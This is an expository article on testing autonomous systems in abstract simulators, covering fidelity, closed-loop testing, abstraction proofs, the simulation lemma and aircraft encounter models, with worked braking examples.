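# Testing autonomous systems in abstract simulators: what they reveal and where they mislead

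## What an abstract simulator leaves out and what testers ask of it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in response to what it encounters, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a software agent that carries out tasks on someone's computer. Developers test these systems in simulators before using them in the real world because simulated runs are cheap, easy to repeat and hurt nobody. Simulators vary widely in how much of the world they include. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, describes a range from simple mocks (pieces of code that return canned answers) to close imitations of sensors and physics.

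An abstract simulator leaves out or simplifies much of the sensing, the physics or the surroundings. It may use a flat map instead of streets, a list of exact positions instead of camera images, or textbook equations instead of real motion. Many papers call such a simulator low-fidelity, and they call a detailed one, which models sensors and physics closely, high-fidelity.

The claim examined here is that a simulator need not copy the world to be useful for testing how a system behaves. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) supports it, describing low-fidelity simulation as an effective and inexpensive way to discover many bugs. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) says that a simulation must represent the real world accurately for tests in it to be valid, but acknowledges in the same passage that even low-fidelity simulation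 can reveal bugs in a robot's navigation. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people use tests for quite different purposes.

### The loop

A simulated test has four parts. The system under test is the vehicle, robot or agent being tested. The scenario is one test case: the starting state, the surroundings and what the other actors do. At each step until the run ends, the simulator takes the system's action, computes the next state of the world and returns new observations. The test oracle is the rule that determines whether a run passes or fails, and it can be as simple as "no collision".

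*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the loop a compact notation. (A cyber-physical system is software joined to physical machinery.) A run produces a series of world states **s**, and a safety property ψ defines which series are acceptable. One such property is "the car never hits a pedestrian", which concerns both the car and the pedestrian, so the tester has to examine the system and its surroundings together. The disturbances **x** are the things in the surroundings that vary and affect the system, such as the moment a pedestrian steps out. With the system and its environment held fixed, the whole simulation is a function f that turns disturbances into states, **s** = f(**x**), and a failure is any **x** for which f(**x**) violates ψ. Most of the trouble with testing in an abstract simulator comes from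 the difference between its f and the real world's.

Chur and colleagues use "failure" to mean that a system doesn't do what it should, and "fault" to mean the incorrect or missing code that causes the failure.

Testers can score an autonomous system more easily without the loop, by showing it recorded data and comparing its answers with what a human did. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this open-loop evaluation, in which the scenarios are fixed and the system's actions don't affect what comes next. A common score is displacement error, the distance between the path the system proposes and the path the human driver took. Guan, Liu and colleagues object in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that such scores often fail to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the system's own mistakes.

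Suppose a planner travels at 15 metres per second, constantly heading half a degree to the left of the lane. Over a four-second window of recorded driving, it ends up only about half a metre off the human's path, and the next window starts again from the human's position. When the same planner actually drives, after 20 seconds it is 2.6 metres off and in the wrong lane. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls this the snowball effect. Drift can also lead to further errors. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a driving policy trained to imitate humans compounds its errors once it leaves the states those humans visited.

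In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it meets next, so this kind of drift can appear. Arnold and Alexander (2013) argued for testing robots this way in *Testing Autonomous Robot Control Software Using Procedural Content Generation*, well before the current driving benchmarks. They argued that a fixed sequence of stimuli is inadequate because a robot changes its environment, which then affects the robot. They instead placed the simulated robot in situations, each with a map, other moving things and a mission, and let events run.

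A simulation can also close the loop only partly. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, distinguishes how the other actors are controlled from where the vehicle's observations come from. In its own design, the car receives fresh simulated observations from wherever it has driven, while the surrounding traffic replays recorded paths. If the car brakes harder than the original driver did, the recorded car behind may hit it, whereas a real driver would have slowed down. European Union Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles is stricter, defining closed-loop testing as testing in which the simulated objects respond to the system's actions.

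### One braking scenario, simulated twice

The running example comes from *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026). A car drives along a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. Three numbers define each case: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, and the trigger distance that sets when the pedestrian starts to cross. The oracle reports a failure if the car is still moving when its distance to the pedestrian falls below a threshold, so a near miss counts as a failure, but a car that has stopped close to the pedestrian passes.

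The detailed version runs in CARLA, a driving simulator with game-engine graphics. CARLA simulates a laser scanner's output as a cloud of points in space, and the car's perception software has to find a pedestrian among them before the planner can act. The simulator then moves the car using rigid-body physics, which treats it as a solid mass and computes its motion from the forces on it.

The abstract version has no points and no detection step. The simulator supplies the ground-truth state, which is the exact positions and speeds it already holds in memory, and a bicycle model moves the car. This model merges the front wheels into one and the rear wheels into one, and joins them by a rigid bar of length L, the wheelbase. The car is described by its position x and y (measured at the rear wheel), its heading θ and its speed v. The driving software supplies an acceleration a and a steering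 angle δ. Then x changes at the rate v cos θ, y at v sin θ, θ at (v/L) tan δ, and v at a.

The bicycle model has no mass and no tyres, and its wheels always roll exactly where they point. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and the wheels turned by 5 degrees, it follows a circle with a radius of 32 metres at any speed. A real car could easily do the same at 10 metres per second, but at 25 metres per second it would need a sideways force of about twice its own weight, which ordinary tyres cannot provide.

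On the straight road of the braking scenario, the steering terms vanish and the model reduces to a speed that falls at the commanded rate. The model ignores wet asphalt and slow brakes unless someone adds a limit on the acceleration a to the equations. Whether the verdict still holds despite this simplification depends on the margin left in the stopping distance, which must be calculated separately. The simulator also cannot reveal a fault in the software that detects pedestrians in laser points, because it produces no laser points for that software to process.

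### What can go separately

This example leaves out both sensing and motion, but a simulator can leave out one and keep the other. A designer can simplify at least six things more or less independently.

| Part of the world | A typical stand-in | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Exact positions and speeds | Missed, late or phantom detections |
| Motion | Geometry without forces | Skids, brake lag, worn tyres |
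| Other actors | Scripted or recorded paths | How people react to the system |
| Maps | A flat grid of free and blocked cells | Slopes, kerbs, errors in the map |
| Time | The world waits while the software computes | Late messages, slow decisions |
| Consequences | An entry in a log, such as "collision" | Injury, damage, what happens afterwards |

Simulators described as "low-fidelity" can simplify very different things. Arnold and Alexander used Stage, a two-dimensional robot simulator. Their terrain was either passable or blocked, with no height, but the robot still had to steer by a simulated laser rangefinder. Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, made nearly the opposite choices for an off-road robot. They kept a physics engine and built the terrain from photographs of the site, but gave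 the robot perfect knowledge of its own position and speed, ignored wheel slip, and left out most of the software the robot would carry. Sorokin and colleagues ran the planning and control software of a real driving system but simplified both sensing and motion, giving the software exact obstacle data and having it steer a bicycle model of the vehicle.

Timing is perhaps the easiest omission to overlook. Neary and colleagues list messages that arrive out of step and the update rate of the decision loop as sources of error, separate from errors in modeling the robot's physical motion. A simulator with excellent physics can still fail to show that a car brakes two tenths of a second late because its processor is busy. Leaving out the robot's complete software stack also allows faster tests, since the stack typically cannot run faster than real time.

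Simulators for software agents most often simplify other actors and the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, the agent's e-mails are answered by scripts instead of colleagues, and its payments go to a fictitious bank.

### Three uses of a test

Testers want to use simulators to find faults, rank versions of a system and estimate how often the system will fail in the real world. Each of these uses requires much more of the simulator than the one before.

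Finding faults places the fewest demands on a simulator. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification, the search for any **x** for which f(**x**) violates ψ. One example is enough, however rare it is. An engineer can replay the run, trace the failure to a line of code and judge whether the code is wrong, even if the simulated road looks unrealistic. The simulator only has to bring the system into a state where the fault has a visible effect. Arnold and Alexander reasoned that their own method has some value if it discovers any flaw, and that the decision to use it is then a question of return on investment. The engineer does need to reproduce the failure, so a simulator that gives different results on identical inputs is a nuisance even if it is otherwise realistic. A search that finds no failures supports only a weak conclusion, limited to the kinds of fault the simulator could have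 exposed.

A developer comparing last month's planner with this month's wants to know which is safer, and a simulator can show this even if its absolute scores are wrong. If the simulated brakes are ten per cent too strong for both versions, both look safer than they are, but their order will often stay the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when an error favours one version. Suppose the new planner is better but comes with a weaker pedestrian detector. A simulator that supplies ground-truth state bypasses the detector, so the new version ranks higher even though it may well be less safe on the road. Replayed traffic can similarly favour an aggressive driving style. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* warns that scores under-penalise aggressive manoeuvres when other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

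To estimate the real failure rate, a tester needs to know how likely each disturbance is, which f cannot provide. Corso and colleagues write this likelihood as p(**x**), and the failure probability is the share of cases that fail when the tester draws them according to p. Finding the most likely failure, an intermediate task they also define, needs p as well. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 simulated braking scenarios, 100 of the pedestrians are running, and the car hits 50 of the runners and nobody else. The simulated failure rate is 5 per cent. If only one real crossing in 200 involves a runner, the same runs give an estimate of 0.25 per cent for the road, twenty times lower, because the car hits half of the runners. The simulated rate is even less reliable if the tester has deliberately searched for failures, since the search fills the sample with them. Even with a perfect p, the estimate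 still depends on how accurate f is.

### Spurious and missed failures

Errors in f show up as wrong verdicts. A verdict is wrong only relative to a reference setting, which may be the real world or a more detailed simulator. Comparing the two verdicts places each scenario in one of four cells.

| | Failure in the reference setting | Pass in the reference setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure in the simulator** | Reproduced failure | Spurious failure |
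| **Pass in the simulator** | Missed failure | Agreed pass |

In the braking scenario, a missed failure occurs when the real scanner loses the pedestrian behind a parked van but the abstract simulator still supplies her exact position. A spurious failure occurs when the abstract car has weaker brakes than the real one and hits a pedestrian the real car would have stopped for. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) traces both errors, at least in part, to the reality gap, the difference between the simulated world and the real one. It describes faults that appear in the field after extensive simulation, and faults found in simulation that are unlikely to occur in the field.

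Sorokin and colleagues regard a missed failure as more serious than a spurious one, because it leaves a real danger undetected, while a spurious failure wastes search effort. That seems right for safety testing, but a spurious failure can still point to a real fault. For example, a planner that crashes when two objects have exactly equal coordinates has defective code, even though noisy sensors may never produce that input on the road.

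Over the same set of scenarios, the simulated failure rate equals the reference rate plus the share of spurious failures minus the share of missed ones, so the two kinds of error can cancel. A simulator and the reference setting could each produce 30 failures in 1,000 runs without sharing a single failing scenario. A tester using that simulator to find faults would get 30 spurious failures and miss all 30 that occur in the reference setting. A matching rate is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is right about any particular scenario.

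### Fidelity for a purpose

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces a particular aspect of the real world, so the term means little unless that aspect is specified. A simulator with realistic rain and pedestrians who follow fixed paths looks more realistic than a flat diagram in which pedestrians stop, hesitate and turn back. But the diagram may be better for testing whether a car gives way sensibly.

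Assurance guidance also judges a simulation by its intended use. The University of York's *Using simulation* says that a simulation should represent the real world sufficiently for its use. In its example, a test of sensing needs close correspondence with raw sensor data and an accurate model of environmental effects, but no detailed model of how the vehicle moves, which suggests that simulations don't fall on a single scale from crude to realistic. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex defines abstraction as selecting the essential aspects of a system and ignoring the rest, on the assumption that the omissions do not significantly affect the tool's intended uses. It defines validation as judging a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". Under that definition, the bicycle model may be adequate for checking that a planner commands the brakes when a pedestrian steps out, but inadequate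 for checking that the car would stop in time on ice.

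## When a result in an abstract model must hold in the real system

A designer who leaves something out of a simulator assumes that the omission won't change a test's verdict. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, have proved that this assumption holds under certain conditions. Few simulators used in testing meet these conditions, but testers can still use the conditions to tell which verdicts they can rely on and which need further evidence.

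### Models that allow too much or too little

An over-approximation is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If all of the model's behaviours obey a safety rule, all of the real system's behaviours obey it too. A failure in the model may be spurious, because the behaviour that broke the rule may be one the real system cannot produce. The guarantee of safety requires showing that every behaviour of the model complies, so a thousand passing test runs are not enough to establish it.

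*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) builds over-approximations of circuits and programs by merging states into groups. The abstract model can move from one group to another whenever some real state in the first can move to some real state in the second. The paper's example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state called "go" lets the abstract light stay in "go" forever, because green can change to yellow. The rule that the light must always turn red again therefore fails in the model, although it holds for the real light.

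The guarantee holds under two conditions. First, the rule must apply to all behaviours, as "the car never hits a pedestrian" does. "The car has some way to reach its destination" requires only one possible behaviour, and the model could satisfy it with a route that doesn't exist in the real system. Second, the model must not merge states that the rule treats differently. A grid that puts "20 centimetres from the pedestrian" and "touching the pedestrian" in the same cell is no use for checking collisions.

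An under-approximation allows only things the real system can do, though perhaps not all of them. Any failure it contains can therefore happen in the real system, but a lack of failures doesn't show that the real system has none. A log of real drives is a simple example. A collision in the log shows that the car can collide, but a log without one doesn't rule out collisions in drives that weren't recorded.

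Most simulators allow some behaviour that the real system cannot produce and omit some that it can. The bicycle model from the braking scenario, for example, permits turns that real tyres cannot manage and leaves out skids. Neither a pass nor a failure in such a model must therefore hold in the real system. To trust either result, a tester needs a further argument about the size or direction of the model's errors.

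### Stopping distances

That argument is easy to make on a straight road. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a pedestrian is standing in its lane, and a run fails if the car reaches her. If the car detects her instantly, it stops in v²/2a = 225/16 = 14.1 metres. If detection takes half a second, the car travels another 7.5 metres before braking and stops in 21.6 metres.

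If the pedestrian is 18 metres away, the car in an abstract simulator with instant detection stops almost 4 metres short of her. The real car, with its half-second delay, hits her at about 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres per hour. The simulator misses this collision only because it omits the delay.

The tester can fix this without simulating a laser scanner. If the engineers know only that the delay is between 0 and 0.6 seconds, the model can allow every delay in that range, which makes it an over-approximation of the real car. The longest possible stopping distance is now 23.1 metres. Whatever the delay, the car will hit a pedestrian less than 14.1 metres away and stop before reaching one more than 23.1 metres away. Between those distances, the model cannot determine whether the car will stop in time.

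These verdicts depend on the range and the braking value both being right. If a wet road can reduce the braking to 6 metres per second squared, the longest stopping distance becomes 27.8 metres, and a pedestrian at 25 metres moves from "certainly safe" to "undecided". A verdict from the model applies to the real car only if there is good evidence for the input values.

### Matching the real system move by move

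For less simple systems, verification researchers use simulation relations, where one system "simulates" another if it can copy it move for move. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) gives the standard definition before loosening it. A simulation relation pairs states of the real system with states of the abstract one. Paired states must look the same to an observer, and for every move the real system can make from a paired state, the abstract system must have a move of the same type that leads to another pair. If every real starting state also has an abstract partner, the abstract system can reach everything that the real one can, so it is an over-approximation. A bisimulation requires the matching to work in both directions, so both passes and failures in the abstract system carry over to the real one.

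Exact matching is too strict for physical machines, because an abstract car one millimetre out of place fails it. Girard and Pappas therefore require only that the observed values of paired states differ by at most δ, at the start and after every move. If the abstract system always stays more than δ away from every unsafe state, the real system is safe. Setting δ to zero gives the exact definition. The error bounds add along a chain of models. If a detailed simulator tracks the real car to within half a metre, and an abstract simulator tracks the detailed one to within 2 metres, the abstract simulator tracks the real car to within 2.5 metres.

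In the braking case, the real car, with a delay of up to 0.6 seconds, is never more than 9 metres ahead of the abstract car, which detects instantly. With δ at 9 metres, the abstract car has to stop more than 9 metres short of the pedestrian to guarantee that the real car is safe, so she must be more than 23.1 metres away, as before. The limit for failures changes. If we know only that the two cars stay within 9 metres of each other, the real car might stop 9 metres earlier than the abstract one, after 5.1 metres, so a failure is certain only for pedestrians closer than that. The earlier calculation put this limit at 14.1 metres because it also used the fact that a delay can only make the car stop later.

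Engineers use the same idea to design controllers. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) constructs the controller using a simpler system that is close to the real one in this sense as a stand-in.

δ is hard to prove because the proof requires a mathematical description of both systems. The most direct distance is between the sets of states that the two systems can reach, but Girard and Pappas say it is impossible to compute exactly for most systems with infinitely many states. Their practical methods use the systems' equations to compute an upper limit on this distance. Nobody has equations for how a neural network will respond to every street, so for a car that steers by camera, δ will probably be an estimate from test drives, which makes the guarantee a statistical claim.

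### Adding detail only where a failure proves spurious

An over-approximation coarse enough to check quickly tends to produce many spurious failures. Clarke and colleagues describe counterexample-guided refinement, which starts with a crude model and adds detail only where a spurious failure shows it is needed. A program first checks the abstract model. If the model passes, the real design passes too, and the program stops. If the model fails, the program tests whether the full design can follow the failing run. If it can, the failure is real. Otherwise the program finds the first point where the full design can no longer follow the run, splits the abstract state there into finer ones to remove the spurious run, and checks again. For the traffic light, splitting "go" back into green and yellow is enough.

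Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest adequate refinement is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly in every case), so their program looks for a reasonably small one instead. They tried it on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells), which two existing versions of the checking software had failed to verify. The new program abstracted 144 of roughly 350 variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error.

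That loop relies on having the complete design to check against. Road testers don't have a complete description of the road, but they can also focus on the cases the model leaves undecided. In the braking example, cases with the pedestrian nearer than 14.1 metres or farther than 23.1 metres need no more work. If the engineers measure the delay and find that it always lies between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, only distances between 17.1 and 20.1 metres remain undecided. The pedestrian at 18 metres is still in that range, so that case is a good candidate for a detailed simulator or a test track.

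Neary and colleagues divided their off-road robot's navigation task into subtasks and gave each a required probability of success. A theorem guarantees a minimum success rate for the whole task if every subtask meets its requirement from every state in which it may start. For instance, three subtasks in a row at 0.98 each give at least 0.94. The researchers first checked the subtasks' success rates in their low-fidelity simulator, and in one case a subtask fell short of its requirement in the real world. The theorem was still valid, but the success probability used for that subtask was wrong. Because the task was divided, they could retrain only that subtask.

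### Perfect sensing is not always the best case

The stopping-distance argument relied on late detection always making things worse. Not all sensing errors have this effect, and a real system can sometimes do better than one with perfect sensing. A collision in a simulator that supplies ground-truth state may therefore not happen with real sensors, even if the rest of the simulator is accurate.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested an emergency-braking system that finds obstacles with a neural network. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, too many to search directly, so one program first tests the system with two extreme stand-ins for the network, one that classifies every image correctly and one that gets every image wrong. Comparing the results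 identifies a "region of uncertainty", the driving situations in which the detector's mistakes might matter. A second program searches only that region for images that the real network misclassifies, and the first then checks whether such a mistake leads to a violation such as a collision. The method looks for failures, and Dreossi and colleagues say that one cannot expect to prove such systems correct.

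This search is efficient, but a tester who ignores every situation where the two extremes agree is assuming that an imperfect detector's results always fall between them. That assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian standing still in the lane, but it can be wrong if the pedestrian is moving.

Suppose the car is 25 metres from a crossing point, again travelling at 15 metres per second. A pedestrian will step into its path in 2.2 seconds and take more than a second to get across. If the car, which is 4.5 metres long, never detects her, it continues at the same speed and clears the point after just under 2 seconds, before she arrives. If it has perfect sensing but its planner brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it reaches the point after 2.5 seconds, still moving at 5 metres per second, and hits her. Perfect sensing therefore leads to a collision that wouldn't occur in a real car whose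 detector missed her. The collision is spurious for that car, although it does expose a fault in the planner.

The opposite mistake, missing a collision, is more dangerous. If the planner can brake at the full 8 metres per second squared, the car stops in 14.1 metres with perfect sensing, and with no detection at all it gets through before the pedestrian, so both tests pass. But if the detector is 0.75 seconds late, the car reaches the crossing point after about 2.3 seconds, when she is already in its path, and hits her at about 2.2 metres per second. A tester who ran only the two extremes would miss this collision, but testing a few delays in between would catch it.

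### Errors that add up over a run

The arguments so far concern what can happen. To estimate how often a system fails, a tester needs to know how far errors in a simulator's probabilities can distort the failure rate. The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They were studying a program that learns by exploring an unknown environment and building a model of it, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be.

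Later work restates the lemma in terms of total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that for every state and action, the simulator's distribution over the next state is within ε of the real one in total variation. Then the simulated and real probabilities of failure over a run of H steps differ by at most Hε.

We can see why by imagining the real system and the simulator running side by side from the same state. As long as the two runs have agreed, we can pair their random outcomes so that they also agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance that they first separate at any given step is therefore at most ε, and the chance that they separate at all in H steps is at most Hε. Runs that never separate get the same verdict, so the two failure probabilities differ by at most Hε.

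A ten-second run with ten steps per second has H = 100. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. If ε is 0.00001, the bound is 0.001. Even then, the real system could fail in one run in a thousand when the simulator shows no failures, and that rate would be alarming for a car that meets pedestrians all day.

The bound is slightly loose because it keeps adding errors for runs that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions and show that it is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps. With ε at 0.01, the overlap after 100 steps is at least about 37 per cent, so the failure probabilities can differ by at most about 0.63. For very small ε, the two bounds are nearly equal.

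No general bound can be tighter, as a version of the two-state example shows. In one model, the system stays in a safe state forever. In the other, it has a 0.01 probability at each step of moving permanently into a failed state. After 100 steps, the probability of failure is 0 in the first model and 0.63 in the second. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the bound is tight, progress has to come from training simulators differently rather than from sharper analysis of the gap.

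### Why the bound has little to say about ordinary simulators

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a simulator always puts the car at 10 metres after one second and the real car is always at 10.01. The two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation is 1, the largest possible, and the bound is uninformative after a single step. Most abstract simulators with fixed equations of motion have this problem. The one-centimetre error doesn't matter if the car stops 5 metres short of the pedestrian, and Girard and Pappas's distance δ, unlike ε, accounts for this.

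The basic bound also sets ε by the worst state, even if the car never enters it. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, a 2023 paper on learned simulators, the lemma instead averages the error over the states and actions that the system meets when it runs in the simulator. Large errors on ice then don't weaken the bound for a test that stays on dry asphalt. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) averages the error over the data from which the simulator was learned, but adds a penalty that grows as the tested system's behavior differs more from that of the system that collected the data. If a developer fits a simulator to data from last month's planner, and this month's planner drives much closer to other cars, the accuracy measured on the old data offers less assurance about the new planner.

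Many errors don't affect the verdict either. In the version of the lemma in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024), an error at a given step counts only to the extent that it changes the expected outcome of the rest of the run. If the simulator misplaces a pedestrian after the car has passed her, that error adds nothing. A car that drifts slightly in its lane can usually steer back, whereas every error in the two-state example leads towards failure and can't be reversed.

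So a simulator with a useless bound may still be accurate about failures. Testers need to measure how often simulators disagree with the real system. They can also use a sample of real runs to correct a simulated failure rate without knowing ε for every state. Establishing a very small ε directly would take many trials, because an event with a probability of 0.00001 occurs on average once in 100,000 trials, and the tester would need that many for every state and action that matters.

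A tester who relies on the bound alone can be certain which of two planners fails less often only if their simulated failure rates differ by more than 2Hε, because each rate can be off by Hε. Similarly, Lobel and Parr find that the real performance of the system that does best in the model can fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the error for a single system.

Kearns and Singh also had to handle the parts of the environment that their learner had barely visited. They count a state as known only once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes well. Their model keeps the known states and sends every move out of them to one extra state, which represents everything unknown and earns no reward. Apart from the small estimation error in the known part, a system's score in this model is no higher than its score in the real environment. A driving simulator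 could treat unmeasured conditions the same way, by counting a run as failed as soon as the car leaves the speeds, road surfaces and traffic for which there is real data. The simulated pass rate would then be a cautious estimate of the real one, and engineers could use the runs that ended early to decide where to measure next.

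## Ways to tie an abstract simulator to the real world

Developers can tie an abstract simulator to the real world by running the system's actual software inside it, drawing its traffic from radar data, or adding measured sensor errors to its exact positions. Where they have no measurements, they can vary the invented parts so much that the system gains nothing by relying on them. Each method ties only one part of the simulation to the real world, which limits what a tester can conclude.

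### The real software behind simulated sensors

In software-in-the-loop testing, the program that would control the real machine runs on an ordinary computer, and a simulator replaces the machine. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model aircraft and small ground vehicles, includes such a simulator. According to the project's documentation page, *Simulation*, the firmware (the autopilot program) sends out motor commands as it would in flight, and a flight dynamics model computes how the vehicle would move in response. The model returns the vehicle's position, speed and other readings, much as sensors would, and the firmware uses them to choose its next commands.

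In this set-up, the control and navigation code is real, while the physics, sensor readings and mission are invented. The ArduPilot project runs its own automatic tests on its simple built-in simulator. Users who want more realistic physics or graphics can connect the same firmware to a commercial flight simulator such as X-Plane.

Running the real firmware in the simulator is best suited to finding faults. If the firmware confuses feet with metres when it calculates the altitude for flying home, a crude flight model is enough to expose the mistake, because the altitude command is wrong whatever the aerodynamics. The engineer also finds the mistake in the code that would run on the aircraft. A version of the navigation logic rewritten for the simulator might lack the fault or contain new ones. Researchers can count how many of ArduPilot's known faults show up this way.

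The method misses faults that depend on the parts it replaces. A fast desktop computer can hide timing faults, and a simulated accelerometer doesn't pick up motor vibration unless someone programs it to. An inaccurate flight model can also mislead an engineer who uses it to tune the controls, because settings that keep a simulated drone steady may make a heavier real one wobble. And because the missions are invented, engineers can't use the share that fail to estimate how often real flights would fail.

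Testers can use this method without seeing the source code. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error search, to look for likely failures in a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration provided the prototype as a compiled program that kept its internal state hidden. The simulated radar had no noise, but the simulator was tied to the real world in a different way, by drawing encounters between aircraft from a statistical model of real air traffic.

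### Encounters drawn from radar tracks

ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS are the last protection against mid-air collisions. They act mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, when they tell pilots to climb, descend or level off. Collisions are too rare for testers to measure the systems' benefit by waiting for them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide rate for jet transports at about one collision in 650 million flight hours. Jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that rate works out to about one collision every nine years.

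Engineers therefore simulate encounters, which they choose using an encounter model, a probabilistic description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. The models developed before ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Engineers search the tracks for encounters and extract variables such as altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate. They then fit a Bayesian network to represent which variables depend on one another and how strongly. For example, aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, so a program that drew altitude and speed separately would produce airliners at cruising speed near the ground.

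A second network gives the probabilities of the next moment's values based on the current ones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) used such a network for the climb and turn rates in its model of aircraft with cooperative equipment such as transponders. To generate a new encounter, a program draws a starting state from the first network, then uses the second to move both aircraft forward step by step. The generated encounter may never have happened, but it statistically resembles real ones.

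Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe how the simulator then moves the aircraft, applies models of the sensors and avoidance logic to determine whether the logic issues a command, and tracks the outcome. In their history of encounter models, the data sets range from 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites to 427,367 encounters from 134 sites, and the simplest models allowed only vertical motion.

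Katz and colleagues explain that the simulator can still treat each aircraft as a point mass, with no wings or fuselage, because testers define failure as a near mid-air collision. This occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and their shape doesn't affect whether they come that close. Shape does affect whether a near collision becomes a real one, and researchers estimate separately that fewer than one in ten do.

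The main safety score is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Earlier simulation studies estimated that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.125) if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) if both do and both pilots respond. A ratio is less sensitive to some errors than an absolute rate. If the model generates twice as many dangerous encounters as it should, but in the right mix, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same.

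Estimating an absolute rate takes many runs. If one encounter in a billion ends in a near collision, a tester would need about 100 billion simulated encounters to estimate the rate to within ten per cent. Importance sampling reduces this number by deliberately drawing dangerous encounters more often. If the encounter model gives an encounter **x** the probability p(**x**) and the tester draws it with probability q(**x**), each failure counts as p(**x**)/q(**x**) of a failure. A failure in an encounter drawn at a thousand times its modelled probability therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The correction works only if the tester knows p, which comes from the radar data.

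Encounter models are unusual among abstract simulators because they can be used to estimate how often a system fails as well as to search for faults. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the encounter sets in use as generally accepted standards for measuring collision-avoidance systems. One set covers a hovering aircraft that meets another that is loitering, passing through, landing or taking off. Engineers designed it to test whether a system can resolve such conflicts, so the failure rate on that set is useful for comparing systems but doesn't estimate the rate in any particular airspace.

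### When the encounter model is wrong

An encounter model describes the traffic its builders observed. *Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (2020) points out that many models were not designed for the airspace where drones are likely to fly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a separate model for small aircraft that may not be in contact with air traffic control, documented in *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008). Since no controller is coordinating the two aircraft in this kind of model, a program can sample their flight paths independently. Katz and colleagues say that there may not be enough data for new types of aircraft, so modellers must rely on expert knowledge. The networks in such a model look the same, but their probabilities come from expert opinion instead of observed traffic.

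Radar tracks also can't show how pilots will respond to a new warning system. Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, criticise models that assume pilots respond the same way in every encounter, because they can lead testers to underestimate the risk of collision. Suppose 100 encounters each trigger an instruction to the pilot, and 10 of them will end in a near collision unless the pilot obeys. If pilots ignore 10 of the 100 instructions at random, about one near collision remains. If five of the ignored instructions fall among the dangerous encounters, perhaps because those call for the most abrupt manoeuvres, five remain. Pilots obey 90% of instructions in both cases, so a model that matches only this overall rate could underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

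Pilots sometimes disobey TCAS instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting TCAS instruction.

Developers can also fit a system too closely to its simulator. The ACAS X team spent 15 months alternating between evaluating the system in simulation and changing its logic. A long process like that can produce a system that exploits quirks of the encounter model, and new encounters from the same model would not expose the problem.

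Flight tests check a simulator against real flights. The developers of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to update and validate their simulation tools. The flights also revealed several performance problems. A later nine-month trial in ordinary operations showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed further changes. Katz and colleagues therefore treat flight testing as essential even for a system that has been extensively simulated.

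### Measured errors on top of exact positions

A simulator can take the behaviour of other aircraft from radar data, but the system under test may still receive perfect information about them. For cars, simulating the sensors in detail is slow and difficult, so *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the planner the ground-truth state with errors added. It learns those errors from real perception software running on real recordings.

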